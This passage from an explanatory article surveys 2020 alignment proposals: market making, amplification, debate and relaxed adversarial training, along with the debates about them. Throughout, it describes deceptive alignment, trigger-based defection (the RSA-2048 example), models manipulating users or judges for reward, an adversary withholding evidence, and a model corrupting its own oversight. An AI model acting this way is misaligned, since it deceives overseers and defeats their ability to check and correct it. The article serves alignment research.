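# Market making, approval-based amplification and amplification with reinforcement learning: alignment proposals of 2020 that were never built

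## What the 2020 proposals had in common

Market making, approval-based amplification and two ways of combining amplification with reinforcement learning are proposed methods for training advanced AI systems safely. Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described three of them in May 2020 in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, and the fourth, market making, soon afterwards. Nobody has trained a system by any of them as specified, though researchers have since tested parts. All four belong to a wider family of proposals meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided.

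### Supervising work that people cannot check

Machine learning needs a training signal, some measure of how well a model is doing. Sometimes a program can supply it, for example by applying the rules of Go to determine who won. For other tasks a person supplies it, by demonstrating the task or judging the model's attempts. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) is about tasks where neither a program nor a person can do this, which it calls "beyond human scale". Its examples include setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do such a task or take in enough of it to judge an attempt. Years of growth figures would reveal something about an economic policy, but waiting for them is far too slow for training.

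When a goal is hard to measure, developers usually train on a proxy. For example, a developer who wants a product to benefit society in the long run can measure user satisfaction instead. The two may correlate well enough until training optimizes heavily for satisfaction. Christiano and colleagues warned that the model may then manipulate users into giving high ratings.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the difficulty of supervising AI as a series of levels. People can demonstrate some tasks. They cannot demonstrate others, such as a robot's backflip, but they can recognize when these are done well. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a human judge to notice, so the judge needs help finding it. The reports of flaws may also be wrong, in which case the judge needs help checking them. Amplification and debate both use AI models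 to provide that help.

### Amplification

Iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed, assumes that someone who cannot do a large task may still be able to split it into smaller ones and do the smallest ones alone. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a collection of servers and routers. A person can ask separately about attacks on the servers and attacks on the routers, and can do the smallest tasks, such as telling whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

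Hubinger writes Amp(M) for a human answering a question with the help of a model M, the human and the model taken together. In imitative amplification, the most straightforward version, developers train M to reproduce the answers of Amp(M), and then repeat the process with the improved M. One round on the network example could go like this:

1. The human receives the question of how to defend the network and puts two sub-questions to M: which attacks threaten the servers, and which threaten the routers?
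2. M answers each sub-question separately.
3. The human reads both answers, considers how an attack on the routers might open a way to the servers, and writes an overall answer. This is the answer of Amp(M).
4. The developers train M to give that overall answer directly, with no human and no sub-questions.

Step 4 is distillation, in which the model M learns to produce in one pass what a slower process produced. Training reduces the distance between M's own answer and the assisted human's answer, ‖M(Q) − Amp(M)(Q)‖, averaged over many questions Q. In the next round, M can answer the whole network question as one step in answering a larger one.

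At the start, M's answers are noise and the human does all the work. M learns the simple answers first, which lets it help the human with slightly harder questions. It then learns those answers too, and the process repeats with harder questions. Amp(M) stays slightly more capable than M as M learns to match it. M can replace the human on a fixed share of the questions.

Suppose that M imitates perfectly and that every human asks two sub-questions. After the first round, M answers like one person working alone. After the second, it answers like a person with two such helpers, or three people in all. The third round brings the total to seven, and the twentieth to more than a million. Training stops changing M only when M answers exactly as Amp(M) does, which is the fixed point M = Amp(M). Unrolling that equation gives an endless tree of humans consulting humans, which Paul Christiano named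 HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH".

HCH is an idealisation, since perfect imitation would take unlimited data, model size and training time. A trained model need not follow the tree's structure when it reasons, because splitting questions into sub-questions only generates training data. The tree is useful only if the questions get smaller at each level, because people who each pass on the same question unchanged will never answer it.

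HCH appealed to Hubinger because it consists only of humans. Developers choose and instruct those humans, so they have some hope of understanding what the limit would do. It is much less clear whether that hope is justified. The humans might carry out a bad policy by accident or on purpose, and an answer persuasive enough to make every reader repeat it would survive any number of rounds. HCH might also be too weak, if hard problems require sudden insights that dividing up the work can't reproduce.

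### Debate

In debate, two models compete to help a human judge answer a question. They state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then the judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a choice of holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that two strong opponents chose to pursue. Debate therefore depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call an empirical claim.

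If the claim holds, a short debate can settle a very large question. Suppose a debater states how many primes there are below a very large number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent says which. The debaters keep halving the disputed range until a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. With optimal play, debate before a judge of limited (polynomial-time) ability can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and no limit on time. A judge who only checks one model's answer can settle only problems in NP, the class whose solutions are easy to verify. Irving and colleagues offered this as an analogy, and human judges may fall well short of it.

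### Hubinger's list and its four criteria

By 2020 there were several such proposals, and most writing about them covered one at a time. Hubinger's overview compared eleven. Seven use models to help supervise models: two versions of imitative amplification, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling (in which M learns to maximise a reward inferred from the feedback of Amp(M)), debate, and the two combinations of amplification with reinforcement learning. Two others train on a reward without such recursive help. The last two restrict what the AI is used for. In "microscope AI", people study a predictive model's internals to find out what it has learned about the world, and never let it act; "STEM AI" is trained only on science, engineering and mathematics. A footnote mentions market making as a further proposal assessed in the same way.

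Hubinger said he had chosen a particular version of each proposal to analyze, and that the proposal's originators might not endorse it. An objection to his approval-based amplification, for instance, may not apply to what someone else meant by the term.

He judged every design on four criteria:

- Outer alignment is whether a model that did perfectly on the training objective would be one that people want. Training for user satisfaction fails if the perfect scorer is a manipulator.
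- Inner alignment is whether training yields a model that in fact pursues the training objective. A model that learned to give honest answers only during training would fail.
- Training competitiveness is whether a developer could afford the procedure without losing its lead. A design fails if its safety check is so hard to pass that rivals finish first.
- Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the work people want advanced AI for. A system that only answers questions fails if that work demands fine motor control.

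The two competitiveness criteria are there to exclude proposals that are safe but don't help anyone, such as doing nothing. Hubinger wanted designs that a leading developer could adopt and that would produce AI able to reduce the danger from other AI, for example by assisting with alignment research.

### Inner alignment and relaxed adversarial training

Every proposal on the list pairs a training signal with some check on the resulting model, because training on a good objective does not guarantee that the model will pursue it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, explains that developers directly control the objective they train on but cannot directly specify the objective that a model develops internally, if it develops one. Hubinger made the same distinction in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021).

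The most troubling case is deceptive alignment, in which a model with an objective other than the intended one behaves well during training so that training does not alter it, then behaves differently once deployed. Such a model would need some grasp of the pressure training puts on it, which it might infer from information in its surroundings, but it would not need to know who was training it. Under imitative amplification, a model that imitates flawlessly on the training questions could therefore be approaching HCH or could be deceptively aligned.

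Ordinary testing does not tell them apart. Hubinger's 2019 post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* starts with an easier case, a model that fails at random. If the model has run for n steps without failing, and nothing else is known about its failure rate (a uniform prior), the chance of at least one failure in the next m steps is m/(n + m + 1). After a million steps without a failure, there is still a roughly even chance of one in the next million. A deceptive model is a harder case because it would wait until the test was over to fail.

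Developers can look for rare failures with adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and the developers penalise the model for misbehaving on them. But the adversary cannot produce some inputs in advance. Christiano's example is the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number published as a factoring challenge. A model that misbehaved only when it saw the factors would pass every test, because no tester could find them, but would misbehave once somebody published them.

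Relaxed adversarial training, Christiano's answer to this problem, asks the adversary only for a description of a situation, such as "the input contains a factorisation of RSA-2048". In the version that Hubinger developed, an overseer estimates how likely the description is to come true in deployment, and how likely the model is to behave catastrophically if it does. (An overseer is a human, alone or helped by models, whose judgement supplies the training signal. Here it is Amp(M).) The estimated risk is the largest product over all descriptions α:

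P(catastrophe) ≈ max over α of P(α) × P(catastrophe | α)

Suppose the overseer thinks one situation has a 1% chance of arising and the model has a 50% chance of behaving catastrophically in it, for a product of 0.5%. A second situation has only a 0.01% chance of arising, but the model would be certain to behave catastrophically in it, so the product is 0.01%. The estimate is the larger product, 0.5%, and training penalises the model accordingly.

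Each product is the probability that the description holds and catastrophe follows, so if the probabilities are accurate, the estimate never exceeds the true risk. It equals the true risk when a single description covers every catastrophic case. "An input on which M behaves catastrophically" always does that, but it doesn't help, because estimating its probability is the original problem, as Hubinger acknowledged. The relaxation replaces finding inputs with judging probabilities, which the overseer can do only by seeing inside the model. Hubinger thought the most critical condition was the existence of a competitive model transparent enough for the overseer to become confident in it.

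A penalty applied throughout training might steer a model away from deception before any occurs, whereas a periodic check may come after the model has learned to hide. But the same penalty could teach a model to pass inspection without being safe. Amp(M) also relies on M, so a misaligned M could corrupt its own oversight.

### Myopia

Deception is hard for an overseer to look for because a deceptive model has an incentive to hide it. Hubinger therefore wanted a simpler property that would rule out deception and that an overseer could verify by inspecting the model's workings. His main candidate was myopia. Posting as evhub (2019), he described a myopic agent in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* as one that considers only how best to answer the question it is given and ignores long-term consequences. A model benefits from deceptive alignment only if it gains by cooperating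 now and defecting later, and a myopic model would not take that later gain into account.

Myopia should also make amplification work better. A model that optimized for its future imitation score could make the human easier to predict. For example, it could return a blank answer so that it only had to imitate an unaided person. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a later post, describes a similar case in which a model gives the human an overly simple plan because it will be easy to imitate the human carrying it out.

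Myopia comes in two strengths. A per-step myopic model optimises only the reward of its present step, such as one answer. A per-episode myopic model may sacrifice reward now for reward later in the same episode, but ignores reward in other episodes. Debate needs the per-episode kind, because a debater must plan several turns ahead. In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger argued that per-step myopia is probably much easier to check, because an inspector only has to find out whether the model plans over several steps at all. Checking per-episode myopia requires finding out how far ahead the model plans and whether its planning extends beyond the current episode.

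Other researchers objected in the comments on Hubinger's 2019 post. Abram Demski noted that a system with a horizon of one second would use up the world's resources in the first half-second if that helped it in the second half. Alex Turner thought myopia did not fit the problem and preferred to penalise a model for gaining power. Hubinger replied that myopia helps capability in amplification, but conceded that without a reliable check a competitive model might only pretend to be myopic. He had never claimed that myopia was sufficient, and said it would have to be combined with an outer-aligned task and adversarial training against ordinary, non-deceptive misalignment. The argument that myopia leads to honesty is fairly convincing for a per-step model. The weak point is inspecting the model for myopia, which required a much better understanding of models' internals than anyone had in 2020.

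The four designs differ in how compatible they are with myopia. Market making trains one model to predict a human's final opinion and a second to find arguments that will change the prediction. Both models can be per-step myopic. Approval-based amplification trains M to give the answers that Amp(M) rates most highly. It can also be per-step myopic, but its limit is generally not HCH. Amplification with an auxiliary reinforcement-learning objective keeps the imitation signal and adds a reward for how well Amp(M) performs in some environment. Hubinger expected a reward spread over many steps to push M away from myopia. Amplification alongside reinforcement learning gives that multi-step reward to a separate agent, trains M to help a human predict the agent's behaviour, and discards the agent before deployment.

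## How market making works and whether it finds the truth

Market making is a variant of debate in which a single model argues both sides. Hubinger's design has two models and a human, H. One model, M, predicts what H will think about a question after reading all the arguments. The other, Adv, writes the arguments and is rewarded in training for making M change its prediction. Hubinger hoped that once no further argument could change M's prediction, it would match the opinion H would hold after seeing all the relevant information. This works only if the predictions settle and the opinion they settle on is worth having, and critics doubted both conditions.

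### The training procedure

In the simplest version, described in *AI safety via market making*, the question has a yes-or-no answer. Training on one question goes like this:

1. M reads the question, along with any arguments so far, and predicts the probability that the human will finally give to "yes".
2. Adv reads the same text and writes the argument that will move M's prediction furthest, in either direction. Adv can put questions of its own to M while doing this.
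3. The new argument joins the text, and M predicts again.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until M's predictions stop changing, or until a set number of rounds has passed.
5. The human reads the question and all the arguments and gives a final estimate.

Each model then receives a loss for every step, a number that training pushes down. If pₜ is M's prediction at step t and h is the human's final estimate, one can write the losses as:

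M's loss = −h log pₜ − (1 − h) log(1 − pₜ)

Adv's loss = −|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

M's loss is the cross-entropy between its prediction and the human's final estimate, which is lowest when the two are equal. Adv's loss is the negative of the size of the shift its argument caused in M's prediction, so a bigger shift means a lower loss. No prediction follows the last argument, so the developers either use h instead or run M once more.

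Suppose the question is whether a bridge is safe to reopen. M starts at 0.5. Adv points out that the repairs passed inspection, and M moves to 0.8. Adv then points out that the inspection took place before last month's flood, and M drops to 0.6. A third argument changes nothing. The human reads everything and settles on 0.6. With natural logarithms, the losses are:

| M's prediction | M's loss | Adv's next argument | Adv's loss |
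|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | The repairs passed inspection | −0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.778 | The inspection came before the flood | −0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.673 | Nothing that moves M | 0 |

M's worst prediction was 0.8, when it accepted the first argument uncritically. Its last prediction was the best possible, because 0.673 is the lowest loss available when the human ends at 0.6. Training on many questions should bring M's first prediction closer to the human's final probability. A fully trained M would predict 0.6 immediately because it would already account for both the inspection and the flood, so Adv would gain nothing by mentioning either. This is a form of distillation, because M learns to give an answer immediately that originally took an exchange of arguments to reach.

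Developers deploy only M. Adv's objective keeps changing as M learns to account for whatever Adv produces, so Hubinger thought Adv was unlikely to be very useful by the end of training.

Neither loss measures whether the bridge is safe, so M's training depends on the truth only through the human's final estimate.

### The market analogy

Market making takes its name from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay $1 if some event happens. If the market puts the probability at p, a "yes" share costs p dollars and a "no" share costs 1 − p. Hubinger imagined a trader with a small budget who can also act to change the event's probability from p to q. This trader can profit by moving the probability away from the market price in either direction. If q is higher than p, the trader buys "yes" shares and expects a profit of (q − p)/p on each dollar. If q is lower, the trader buys "no"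 shares and expects (p − q)/(1 − p).

If the price in such a market is stable even with traders like this present, it must already reflect what they could do. The price is then roughly the probability of the event after every possible manipulation, including those nobody has carried out yet.

In market making, the event is the human's final opinion and the manipulations are arguments. M acts as the market maker, who quotes a price, and Adv acts as the trader. A stable price is then an estimate of the human's reflective equilibrium, the opinion they would hold after considering every argument and would no longer revise.

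The analogy isn't exact, because the trader's profit, as Hubinger noted, resembles the distance between p and q but has a different slope on each side. In the bridge example, a trader with $10 could buy 20 "yes" shares at $0.50 before revealing the inspection and expect $16 back, a profit of $6. Before revealing the flood, the trader could buy 50 "no" shares at $0.20 and expect $20 back, a profit of $10. In a real market, the trader would therefore earn more from the second argument, which goes against a confident prediction, whereas Adv's loss favours the first. Training also stops after a limited number of steps. Hubinger answered that if training runs until M's predictions converge, no single further argument should move them much.

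### Open questions, cross-examination and oversight

A system that only answers yes or no is of limited use, especially if it cannot explain itself and is sometimes wrong. Hubinger's extension has M output a probability distribution over all the strings the human might write as a final answer, which a language model represents naturally. Adv's reward now depends on how badly M's earlier distribution predicts its later one. After training, M can produce samples of the human's considered answer in ordinary text.

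Hubinger argued that for open questions, market making should come closer than debate to a reflective equilibrium. It should expose the human to the arguments for every position that could be convincing, while debate exposes the judge to the best arguments for the two most convincing positions. He therefore thought there was a reasonably strong case that market making is at least as outer aligned as debate.

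Hubinger proposed adapting a safeguard from debate to market making. In the version of debate he had analysed in his overview, each debater can cross-examine earlier versions of its opponent and inspect them with transparency tools. In market making, every argument would come with a snapshot of Adv as it was when it wrote the argument. If Adv moves M from 0.5 to 0.9 with a lie, then at the next step it can question the snapshot, find a contradiction or direct signs of deception in the snapshot's internals, and show this to the human. The human should then disregard the lie, M should return to about 0.5, and Adv earns 0.4 for exposing the lie.

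Adv has also received a reward of 0.4 for the lie, so at first it is rewarded both for lying and for exposing the lie. This changes once M has learned that later arguments expose lies. M's prediction then stops moving in response to such a lie, because the lie will not affect the human's final answer, and Adv gets no reward for it. Adv is still rewarded for lies that nobody can expose.

Cross-examination does nothing about M, the model people will use. Hubinger proposed adding an oversight term to M's loss, following relaxed adversarial training. The human, with M's help, judges whether M is still myopic, and M's loss goes up if it isn't. Adv gets a similar term, also with M assisting. Hubinger expected the oversight to improve as M got better at predicting the human's considered beliefs, provided that training included many questions relevant to oversight. Amplification also relies on the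 model to help the human inspect it, but it has only one model to keep inner aligned, while market making has two.

Hubinger thought fine-tuning a language model would probably be enough to train both models at a competitive cost, but he called for experiments. Holmes's *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (2024) later reported small experiments, as did *From Competition to Coordination* (2025).

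### Buying the truth from a liar

While working on the proposal, Hubinger discovered that it resembled an older idea of Katja Grace's. In *How to buy a truth from a liar*, Grace imagines someone who wants the answer to a yes-or-no question and knows an expert with a lot of evidence. The expert can't fake evidence, because the buyer can check each piece, but could make a case for either side by choosing which pieces to show. The buyer can't pay only for true answers, because that would require knowing which answers are true.

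Grace's solution is to pay the expert each time the buyer changes their mind within a fixed period. An expert who left the buyer with the wrong conclusion would miss a payment, because showing the remaining evidence would have changed the buyer's mind once more. The expert's most profitable strategy therefore leaves the buyer with the right conclusion, though perhaps not with all the evidence.

A buyer could cheat by privately accepting the evidence but never admitting it. To prevent this, Grace suggested that the buyer commit in advance to act or bet on whatever they officially believe when the period ends. The scheme requires only that the buyer might change their mind after seeing all the evidence. Grace thought it could work even for questions about what one ought to do, and without the expert sharing the buyer's values.

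According to Hubinger, Paul Christiano concluded that the scheme was untenable. A liar who plans ahead would split the information into ever smaller pieces to collect more money. Hubinger's Adv has a similar incentive, although its reward depends on the size of each shift, not the number of changes of mind.

Splitting evidence across several arguments doesn't always increase the total reward under Hubinger's rule. If all the evidence points the same way, a single argument that moves M's prediction from 0.5 to 0.8 gets a reward of 0.3, and three arguments that each move it by 0.1 get the same total.

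Suppose instead that Adv has mixed evidence, with three pieces for "yes" that each triple the odds and three for "no" that each cut the odds to a third. M starts at 0.5 and takes each piece at face value.

- If Adv presents all six pieces together, they cancel out and Adv earns nothing.
- If it presents the three "yes" pieces together and then the three "no" pieces, M goes from 0.5 to 0.96 and back, and Adv earns about 0.93.
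- If it alternates, one piece at a time, M moves between 0.5 and 0.75 six times, and Adv earns 1.5.

Christiano's worry about ever smaller pieces of evidence applies even to a more sophisticated M that doesn't take evidence at face value. Adv still has an incentive to use smaller pieces whenever M can't predict which way the next one will point. Suppose M's prediction starts at 0.5 and each piece moves it up or down by 0.1 with equal chance until it reaches 0 or 1. This takes 25 pieces on average, for an average total reward of 2.5. Pieces half the size take 100 steps on average and earn 5, while one decisive argument would earn 0.5.

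Training has to stop at some point, so if Adv releases its evidence slowly, the exchange may end before the human has seen most of it.

A per-step myopic Adv is optimized only for the shift its current argument causes, so it would not ration evidence. In the example with six pieces, it would present all three "yes" pieces at once, because moving M from 0.5 to 0.96 is a larger shift than moving it to 0.75. At the next step it would present all the "no" pieces. Hubinger regarded the need for myopia as more of an advantage than a drawback, because other proposals also need some form of it and market making can use the per-step kind.

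### Adding up a long list

Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, liked the simplicity of finding the point where the human no longer changes their mind. But in the comments on *AI safety via market making*, Shah argued that a human could learn much less from market making than from a debate of the same length, because a debate judge only has to identify the better of two arguments, while the human in market making has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments alone, without trusting their source.

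Shah's example was a sum of N numbers, where each argument may mention only two numbers and state their total. Debaters can keep halving the list, as in the example of counting primes, so they need only about ten rounds to reduce a sum of 1,024 numbers to a claim the judge can check. Market making would need 1,023 additions. Adv can't just state the sum of half the list, because the human has no reason to believe it and there is no opponent to challenge it. Market making would therefore either answer fewer questions than debate or need much longer transcripts, which would take more compute to train.

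Hubinger replied that market making could solve the problem in a single step if Adv were allowed to quote M's own predictions. The human would listen to only two kinds of argument. If the list has one number, Adv may give that number as the sum. If the list is longer, Adv may quote M's predicted sum for each half and add the two.

If M predicts that the first half of the list 3, 5, 2, 7 sums to 8 and the second half to 9, the human can check that 8 + 9 = 17. If M had predicted 20 for the whole list, Adv could earn reward by making this argument, and M would learn to predict 17. Adv can also correct any mistake M makes about a single number. If M is right about every shorter list, Adv can correct any mistake about a longer one. By induction, the only M that Adv cannot exploit is one that predicts every sum correctly.

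Shah replied that the human now trusts M about things the human can't check. M's answers are often wrong early in training. If Adv quoted one, the human would treat it as correct, and training would push M in the wrong direction. Summing a list works because every claim rests on claims about shorter lists, down to single numbers that the human can check, but claims in general need not rest on simpler ones. Adv could defend "8 − 5 = 2" by quoting M's prediction that 2 + 5 = 8, and defend "2 + 5 = 8" by quoting M's prediction that 8 − 5 = 2. Both are false, but each follows from the other. Shah asked readers to imagine equations so long that the human could check each step of algebra but not the result.

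Hubinger accepted that the sub-questions have to get smaller, and noted that amplification has the same requirement. He said the human could, in theory, ensure this for any question a computer can settle. Shah agreed that this was possible in theory but did not believe a human could do it in practice. He compared Hubinger's claim to saying that a human could, in theory, provide a reward that captured everything they wanted.

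Another commenter suggested that the honest argument would usually be more convincing. If the last number in a list is 12 and M predicts that the others sum to 143, adding the two gives 155. A human who knows that a half-trained M is more reliable on easier cases should prefer that addition to a roundabout subtraction. Correct answers would then gradually spread from short lists to longer ones. Shah thought this plausible for simple algorithms but pointed out that for most questions nobody can say what the simpler case would be. It's hard to see, for example, which easier questions M should be able to answer before it can evaluate an economic policy.

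Small errors are also a problem. One commenter pointed out that a longer chain of sub-answers is more likely to contain a mistake by M, and training may then not reward the correct answer. If M got 1% of additions wrong, independently, it would add 128 numbers without a mistake only 28% of the time. Hubinger's proof doesn't address this because it describes an M that has finished training and makes no mistakes.

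Shah did think that in practice some other argument might always break a circle like the one with 8 and 5, and he wanted to see experiments. On this point he preferred debate, because a debate sets out a whole line of reasoning, and an opponent can point out that the reasoning is circular if the circle is short enough to fit in the debate.

### Whether the predictions settle

Shah's other main objection was that training might never reach a stable prediction. Suppose N coins have been flipped and the question is how many came up heads. M and Adv can see every coin, but the human can look at only one per argument. The human counts the heads seen so far and assumes half the remaining coins are heads.

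Suppose there are 1,000 coins, 520 of them heads, and time for ten arguments. Adv reveals a random coin each time. Each coin moves the human's estimate of the number of heads by 0.5, up for heads and down for tails. M's prediction moves by almost as much, since M can't predict which coin Adv will reveal next. Adv therefore gains about 0.5 at every step.

After seeing ten coins, the human's estimate must lie between 495 and 505, whatever the coins show. M is trained to predict that estimate, so it learns to output something close to 500 even though it has the right answer. Adv would gain nothing if M always answered 520, but 520 would be a bad prediction of the human's estimate.

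The human could avoid this problem by using Hubinger's trick of asking M about each half of the coins and adding the results. Shah acknowledged this but did not think it reasonable to assume that humans would discover such a strategy for every question they might ask.

An exchange long enough to reveal every coin might not help either. Shah suspected that Adv would learn to withhold information at random. Adv gets no reward for always revealing everything, because M can then give the true count from the start. But if Adv reveals coins only some of the time, M can't reliably predict what the human will end up knowing, so each revelation changes M's prediction.

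Hubinger agreed that market making breaks if Adv withholds information to keep M uncertain, but objected that such an Adv is highly non-myopic. Shah disagreed, arguing that once M has adapted to random withholding, Adv gains something at every step, so the strategy is better even step by step.

They were using different definitions of myopia. Hubinger meant an agent that takes M as it is and chooses the argument with the best immediate effect. He didn't count an Adv as myopic if it considers how its general way of behaving has shaped M's expectations. He compared this to the difference between a causal decision theorist, who considers only what an action will bring about, and an evidential one, who also considers what the choice indicates about everything else. The distinction also mattered to him because an agent that reasons like the evidential one can still be deceptive.

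Shah then asked how to train an Adv that was myopic in Hubinger's sense. Hubinger suggested starting with an ordinary method such as policy gradients, which raises the probability of actions that earned a high reward and gives no incentive to plan beyond the current step. He conceded that this would not guarantee myopia. A guarantee would need the extra oversight, and whether that would work was "still pretty unknown".

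Even if the oversight works, nothing in Hubinger's definition keeps Adv revealing all the coins. Once M gives the true count and ignores everything Adv says, Adv gets zero reward for every argument. If Adv's behaviour then drifts, the human's final estimates change, M has to adapt, and Adv begins to gain reward by withholding coins at random.

Debate has an advantage here because it is a two-player zero-sum game, and Shah thought one could prove that training debaters against each other converges to an equilibrium. Market making is not such a game. Adv is supposed to care only about the present step, but its argument changes what it will face at the next one. Shah said Adv's training would not be solving a well-posed problem. He guessed that market making would not reach the true answer in the coin example, even with unlimited data and model capacity, and said he might write some code to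 find out.

### The comparison with complexity classes

Hubinger developed his reply about sums into a more general comparison, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, in July 2020. It extends the analogy that Irving and colleagues had drawn for debate, where the human becomes an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the length of the question. Hubinger's version makes three assumptions:

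- The human can solve every problem in P, the class solvable in polynomial time, and nothing harder.
- The models can be as powerful as training requires.
- The human can consult M during training, and M's answers take the human no time to obtain.

A proposal "accesses" a class if, for every problem in it, the human has some strategy under which any perfectly trained M gives the right answer. The results are lower bounds, so a proposal may access classes beyond those proved so far.

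Market making at first seemed to have an edge. Hubinger's original list put it in EXP, above debate and the basic form of imitative amplification, both in PSPACE. Within a week, he found that the same proof worked for several of the others, and published a corrected list in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*:

| Class | Problems in the class | Proposals that access it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in polynomial time | Imitating a human |
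| PSPACE | Solvable with a polynomial amount of memory | Debate |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | Market making, imitative amplification, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling |
| NEXP | Solutions checkable in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Any yes-or-no problem that some program always settles | Market making with pointers, imitative amplification with pointers |

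A pointer is a reference to a piece of text that may be far too long to read. The human can pass the pointer on without reading the text, or read only part of it.

The proof that market making with pointers reaches R resembles the proof for sums. The human wants to know whether a long computation will end in "accept" or "reject", and at each state of the computation listens to only two kinds of argument. If the next step ends the computation, Adv can give the result. Otherwise, Adv can give the next state and M's prediction from that state. The human can check a single step. M must be right when the computation is one step from the end, since Adv could otherwise correct it. M must then be right two steps from the end, and so on back to the beginning.

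Without pointers, the computer's full memory might be too long for the human to read. The proof for EXP avoids this problem by using questions about one memory cell at one moment. These questions stay short even for enormous computations. For example, the step number 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits.

Shah had placed market making much lower, by analogy with NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. He argued that the human reaches the right answer only if Adv can fit a complete, checkable case into the transcript. This does not contradict Hubinger's proofs, because Shah assumes a human who accepts nothing without checking it, while Hubinger assumes one who accepts M's answers to sub-questions. The gap between NP and R is what the human gains by trusting M, and the proofs establish that this trust is justified only when M's training is already perfect.

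Several readers doubted that they could learn much about real systems from the complexity classes. One pointed out that nobody can build a machine that solves large problems outside P, so no real M could reach the optimum the proofs describe, and arguments for safety at that optimum might not carry over. Another noted that complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, while people have fixed limits. A person can solve a tiny instance of a hard problem but can't multiply a trillion numbers, which counts as easy because it is in P. A commenter also found the new proofs less persuasive than the original one for debate. Debate should work in practice by narrowing a dispute to a single disagreement, but nobody expects market making to work by simulating a computer one step at a time.

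Hubinger said it was reasonable to treat the proofs as something like analogies that help show how powerful each proposal is in theory. They are useful for that, but they give no reason to prefer market making to amplification, since the two match in complexity class both with and without pointers. The proofs also don't bear on Shah's doubts about whether training would converge.

### Settled opinions that are false

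Even if M's predictions settle, the human may have stopped changing their mind for a bad reason. Hubinger accepted that some false arguments might be more convincing than any true one, even to someone who had heard every possible reply. He thought market making's outcome was probably better than debate's because market making isn't limited to two positions, but he did not believe this very strongly.

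A commenter named Ofer described a more direct failure. Adv's first argument could manipulate the human into adopting an extreme opinion and refusing to read anything else. M would correctly predict this, Adv would receive a very large reward, and later arguments could not undo the damage because the human would never read them. Ofer noted that debate seems to have the same problem.

Some questions may take too long to settle. Another commenter asked what would have happened if an educated person in 1690 had been asked "Is liberal democracy a good idea?" People have argued about it for centuries and are still far from a reflective equilibrium. If training always stopped after a fixed number of rounds, M would learn to predict whatever the human believed at that point, which might depend mostly on the person's background and temperament. Training could instead continue until the predictions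 converged and drop any question that took too long, but then M would learn only from questions that people can settle fairly quickly.

Hubinger intended training to run until convergence. He said he could not really say how M would handle a question that needed more time than any it had been trained on, because the answer depended on unknown facts about neural networks. He guessed that current methods, scaled up, would produce a deceptive model. If the model was not deceptive, he expected it to pursue some odd proxy. If it did report what the human would think after some number of steps, he guessed that it would average over many possible stopping points, because that seemed simpler than a fixed cut-off.

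The commenter was thinking of urgent decisions, such as whether to join an AI-based system of government, when people would most want an adviser whose thinking was ahead of their own. Hubinger did not claim to have solved this. He presented market making as a good training target with some properties that might make inner alignment easier, but said that reaching it would still be quite difficult.

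### Predictions that influence what they predict

Hubinger raised another problem with M's loss in a footnote to *AI safety via market making*. If the human sees M's prediction of their opinion, the prediction can change that opinion. M could then become more accurate by influencing the human rather than by using better information.

In the extreme case, the human trusts M completely and adopts whatever probability it gives. Every prediction is then exactly right, but the loss still varies. It is 0.693 if M predicts 0.5 and only 0.056 if M predicts 0.99. An M that took its own influence into account would therefore push the human towards certainty, and the loss would be the same whether the answer was "yes" or "no".

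As a remedy, Hubinger wanted M to behave like a counterfactual oracle, a system that predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction. Such an M can be myopic and still predict well. He contrasted it with a "Predict-O-Matic", a predictor that takes the effects of its own output into account. Both can fit the training data, so he wanted the myopia check to make sure training had produced a counterfactual oracle and not a Predict-O-Matic.

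In the basic procedure, M has little opportunity to influence the human, who reads Adv's arguments and not M's predictions. It has more in the version from Hubinger's reply to Shah, where Adv quotes M's answers and the human relies on them. If the task is to add up the list 3, 5, 2, 7, M could predict 10 for the first half, 9 for the second and 19 for the whole. The human would check that 10 + 9 = 19 and agree, and M's prediction for the whole list would receive the best possible score. Only separate training on the first half, where Adv could point out that 3 + 5 = 8, would correct the error. A myopic M would have no reason to answer one question wrongly to make its answer to another look right. Myopia therefore matters most in the version of market making that lets M answer questions the human can't check.

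## Tests and extensions of market making

Hubinger and Shah disagreed mainly about whether M's predictions would converge in training and whether Adv would learn to withhold evidence. Experiments could largely answer both questions, but as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published one that trained either model. The two existing implementations used language models without training them, and a 2026 theory paper proposes a different reward.

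Few people have followed up on market making. The AI Alignment Forum's *Market making (AI safety technique)* page lists three posts, including Hubinger's original. Papers on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may know more than their supervisors, tend to cite market making but test debate. Two examples are *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) and *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025).

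### A notebook without training

Cameron Holmes wrote the 2024 implementation for a course on AI alignment, where it won the scalable oversight prize. It is a toy version in a notebook that combines code with explanation, and it uses language models whose weights anyone can download.

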